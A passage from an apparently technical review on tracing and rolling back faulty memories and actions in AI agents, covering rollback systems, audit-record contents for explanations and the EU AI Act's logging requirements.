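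An explanation can also contain events that a rollback should keep. In the four-event example, a search that maximises signed fidelity returned {a, c}, although nothing is wrong with c. Explainers search backwards from one output for the events that mattered to it. A rollback has to start from the fault and follow its consequences forwards, whether or not they affected that output.

Tracing a fault's effects requires a record of what each step used. Undoing everything that happened after the fault would be safe but wasteful, since much of it may be unrelated. Undoing only what shares a file or a database row with the fault may miss a claim that an agent repeated in its own words. Using Zhao's grades for dependency links, an operator might reverse an action automatically when the log shows that it used the faulty record, and ask a person to decide when the link is only inferred.

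Redundancy also matters in another way. In the masked log, a and b look interchangeable. If b repeats a, it has to be removed too, but it can stay if it comes from someone who checked the facts independently and reached the same conclusion. The TGNN in the example gives a logit of 2.0 in both cases, so its explanation doesn't show which one applies.

### A rollback system for faulty memories

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this distinction. It relies on another tool to identify the faulty records in an agent's long-term memory, then repairs the agent in five stages.

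1. It builds a graph from the identifiers that the agent's software logged, showing which memories, tool results and claims each step used.
2. It follows the links forward from each faulty memory. A step that merely came later doesn't count as affected.
3. It looks for independent support. An affected claim can stay if it also cites at least one memory, claim or tool result that the fault didn't reach.
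4. It deletes the faulty memories, sets aside unsupported memories derived from them and marks unsupported steps as invalid.
5. It runs again only those invalid steps that could influence the final answer, and produces a new answer.

The check in the third stage is lenient. For example, it keeps a whole travel plan if one sound source supports the destination, even if the budget came from the faulty memory. Without the check, the system recovered slightly more cases (88.0% instead of 85.3%) but lost some sound memories and did more work.

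The main test has 150 cases from shopping, travel and customer support. The researchers planted one to three faults in each, such as a false record or one that should have been deleted. They counted a case as recovered if the new answer was correct. They then asked the same question again with the repaired memory to see whether the failure returned. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

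| Method | Recovered | Failed again | Recovered and stayed correct | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided rollback | 128 | 34 | 94 | 5.7 |
| The same, but replaying nearly the whole run | 126 | 9 | 117 | 24.0 |
| Language model decides what to repair | 116 | 14 | 102 | 9.8 |
| Erase all memory | 61 | 12 | 49 | 4.0 |
| Delete the memories the agent retrieved | 51 | 22 | 29 | 4.1 |

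The system recovered 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% for the language-model repair, and used 42% fewer model calls. But the failure returned in 26.6% of the system's recovered cases, compared with 12.1% for the language-model repair, which therefore produced more lasting repairs (102 to 94). Wang and colleagues trace the higher recurrence mainly to outdated records, for which 78% of failures came back. Replaying more of the run prevented most of these recurrences, at about four times the cost.

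On 50 harder cases adapted from another benchmark, most with several faults, the system recovered 68% and the next best method 54%. Its failures rarely recurred in these cases. All the results come from single runs.

The experiments hardly tested the removal of derived memories. Of 143 candidates in the main test, 141 kept some trusted support, and the system set none aside. The repairs consisted mostly of deleting the faults that the other tool identified and recomputing the answer. The method also needs software that records which memories each claim used, and many existing agent logs don't contain this information.

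### Effects that no one can take back

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into what it knows and what it has changed in the world. Its knowledge is data, so one can always cut the record back to an earlier point. Whether one can reverse an outside change depends on the action. Looking up a price needs no reversal, some actions have a countermeasure, and others have no acceptable countermeasure.

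*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores an agent's messages and working files together, so that the two match. The agent then continues with a summary of what it tried before. On 82 engineering tasks, agents completed more tasks this way than by continuing forward or starting over, with both language models tested. But AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It can't undo network requests or calls to other services.

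For outside changes, developers can prepare compensating actions, such as a refund for a payment. According to *POLAR* (2026), the planning system SagaLLM writes these when it sets up a workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails, while STRATUS has an undo agent that keeps a stack of completed actions. A refund returns the money, but both transactions stay in the accounts. If an agent has emailed a confidential file, deleting the file from its workspace does not change who has read it, so *Can You Undo It?* (2026) does not count a restored file as proof that a disclosure has been undone. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives another example, a robot that injures someone, and adds that users may monitor their agents less carefully if they can roll back actions.

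Restoring an earlier state can cause errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the risk that an agent may resend a payment request in slightly different words and the server may treat it as new. The agent's memories of the abandoned attempt may also no longer be true. For example, if a rollback removes a file the agent created, the agent's note that the file exists becomes false. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) addresses this by deciding separately which information should survive a rollback.

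The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. It recommends storing, with every external action, a reference to the records that justified it, so that an operator who later discovers a false record can list the payments and messages that relied on it. These references would probably be more useful for a rollback than a better explainer.

### What an explanation would have to store

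An explanation could still be part of an audit record if someone else can check it, but a list of three events with weights doesn't give them enough to do so. The table is a proposal based on the failures and ambiguities of the methods above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Stored item | Reason |
|---|---|
| The original log, with protection against later changes | Whether an event looks decisive depends on what else the log contains. |
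| The exact model version and its code | A retrained or corrected detector may give a different score. |
| The node memory just before the prediction | The memory contains traces of events outside the candidate set, and it depends on how the software grouped events into batches. |
| The candidate events | An event that the explainer never considered can't appear in the explanation. |
| The definition of an absent event | Deleting an event and replacing it with an average one can give different results. |
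| The random seed, settings and search budget | A longer search may find a smaller or better set. |
| The model's output on the full history, on the explanation alone and without the explanation | These three numbers show whether the set is sufficient, whether removing it flips the answer, or neither. |
| Other sets of the same size and their outputs | An explanation may be one of several that work equally well. |

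To protect the log, an operator can compute its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, and store the hash where neither the agent nor its developers can alter it. A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the log since the hash was computed, so it can't reveal an event that the system never recorded.

For the four-event example, the record would give a logit of 2.0 on the full history, 2.0 with only *a*, and 2.0 without *a*. It would also list *b* as a rival with the same three numbers. A reader would see that *a* is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary. With only the first two numbers, the reader could conclude that the prediction depended entirely on *a*.

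The rival sets should include random sets as well as the runners-up from the search, because small sets often preserved TGN's wrong predictions regardless of which events they contained. Scoring a hundred rival sets takes a hundred more runs of the model, which is a modest amount of extra computation for most TGNNs.

An auditor would first check that the stored model returns the recorded score on the full history, then repeat the masked runs and perhaps search for a better explanation. For a claim about an agent's failure, the record should also include the step at which the replays began, the number of replays, the outcome of each, and how closely a replay without changes matched the original run. A random seed is not enough to reproduce the replays if the language model runs on someone else's server.

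A record that passes all these checks shows that the explanation describes the model correctly. Assigning responsibility requires further evidence about who could have prevented the error and whose job it was to do so. If Assistant trusted a false document, the fault may lie with the person who uploaded it or the developer who left out a check, and the graph may not have a node for either of them.

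### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, to monitoring it after it goes on the market, and to monitoring its operation. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. These include the time of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the results.

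Article 19 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

These duties don't apply yet. The 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them from the general date of 2 August 2026 because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products under Annex I. The amendments didn't change the wording of Articles 12 and 19.

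A system put on the market before the date that applies to it comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. For some regulated products, the European Commission can limit the logging duties where other EU law already gives equivalent protection. Many intrusion detectors and language-model agents may fall outside the logging duties, which apply only to uses that the Act classifies as high-risk.

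Article 12 doesn't mention explanations, node memory, dependency links or rollback. Its wording is general, so the level of detail it requires is debatable. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for ICML 2026, argues that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough when people and AI systems work together. It proposes also recording who had authority at each point, when a person exercised oversight and who made the final decision. This is the paper's interpretation of the law, but such entries would help show who was responsible, which a TGNN explanation doesn't address.

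The minimum retention period for logs could also be too short for checking an explanation. An auditor with only six months of logs couldn't rebuild TGN's memory if it contains traces of older events. The operator would have to keep older logs or store a copy of the memory with each decision that someone might later contest.
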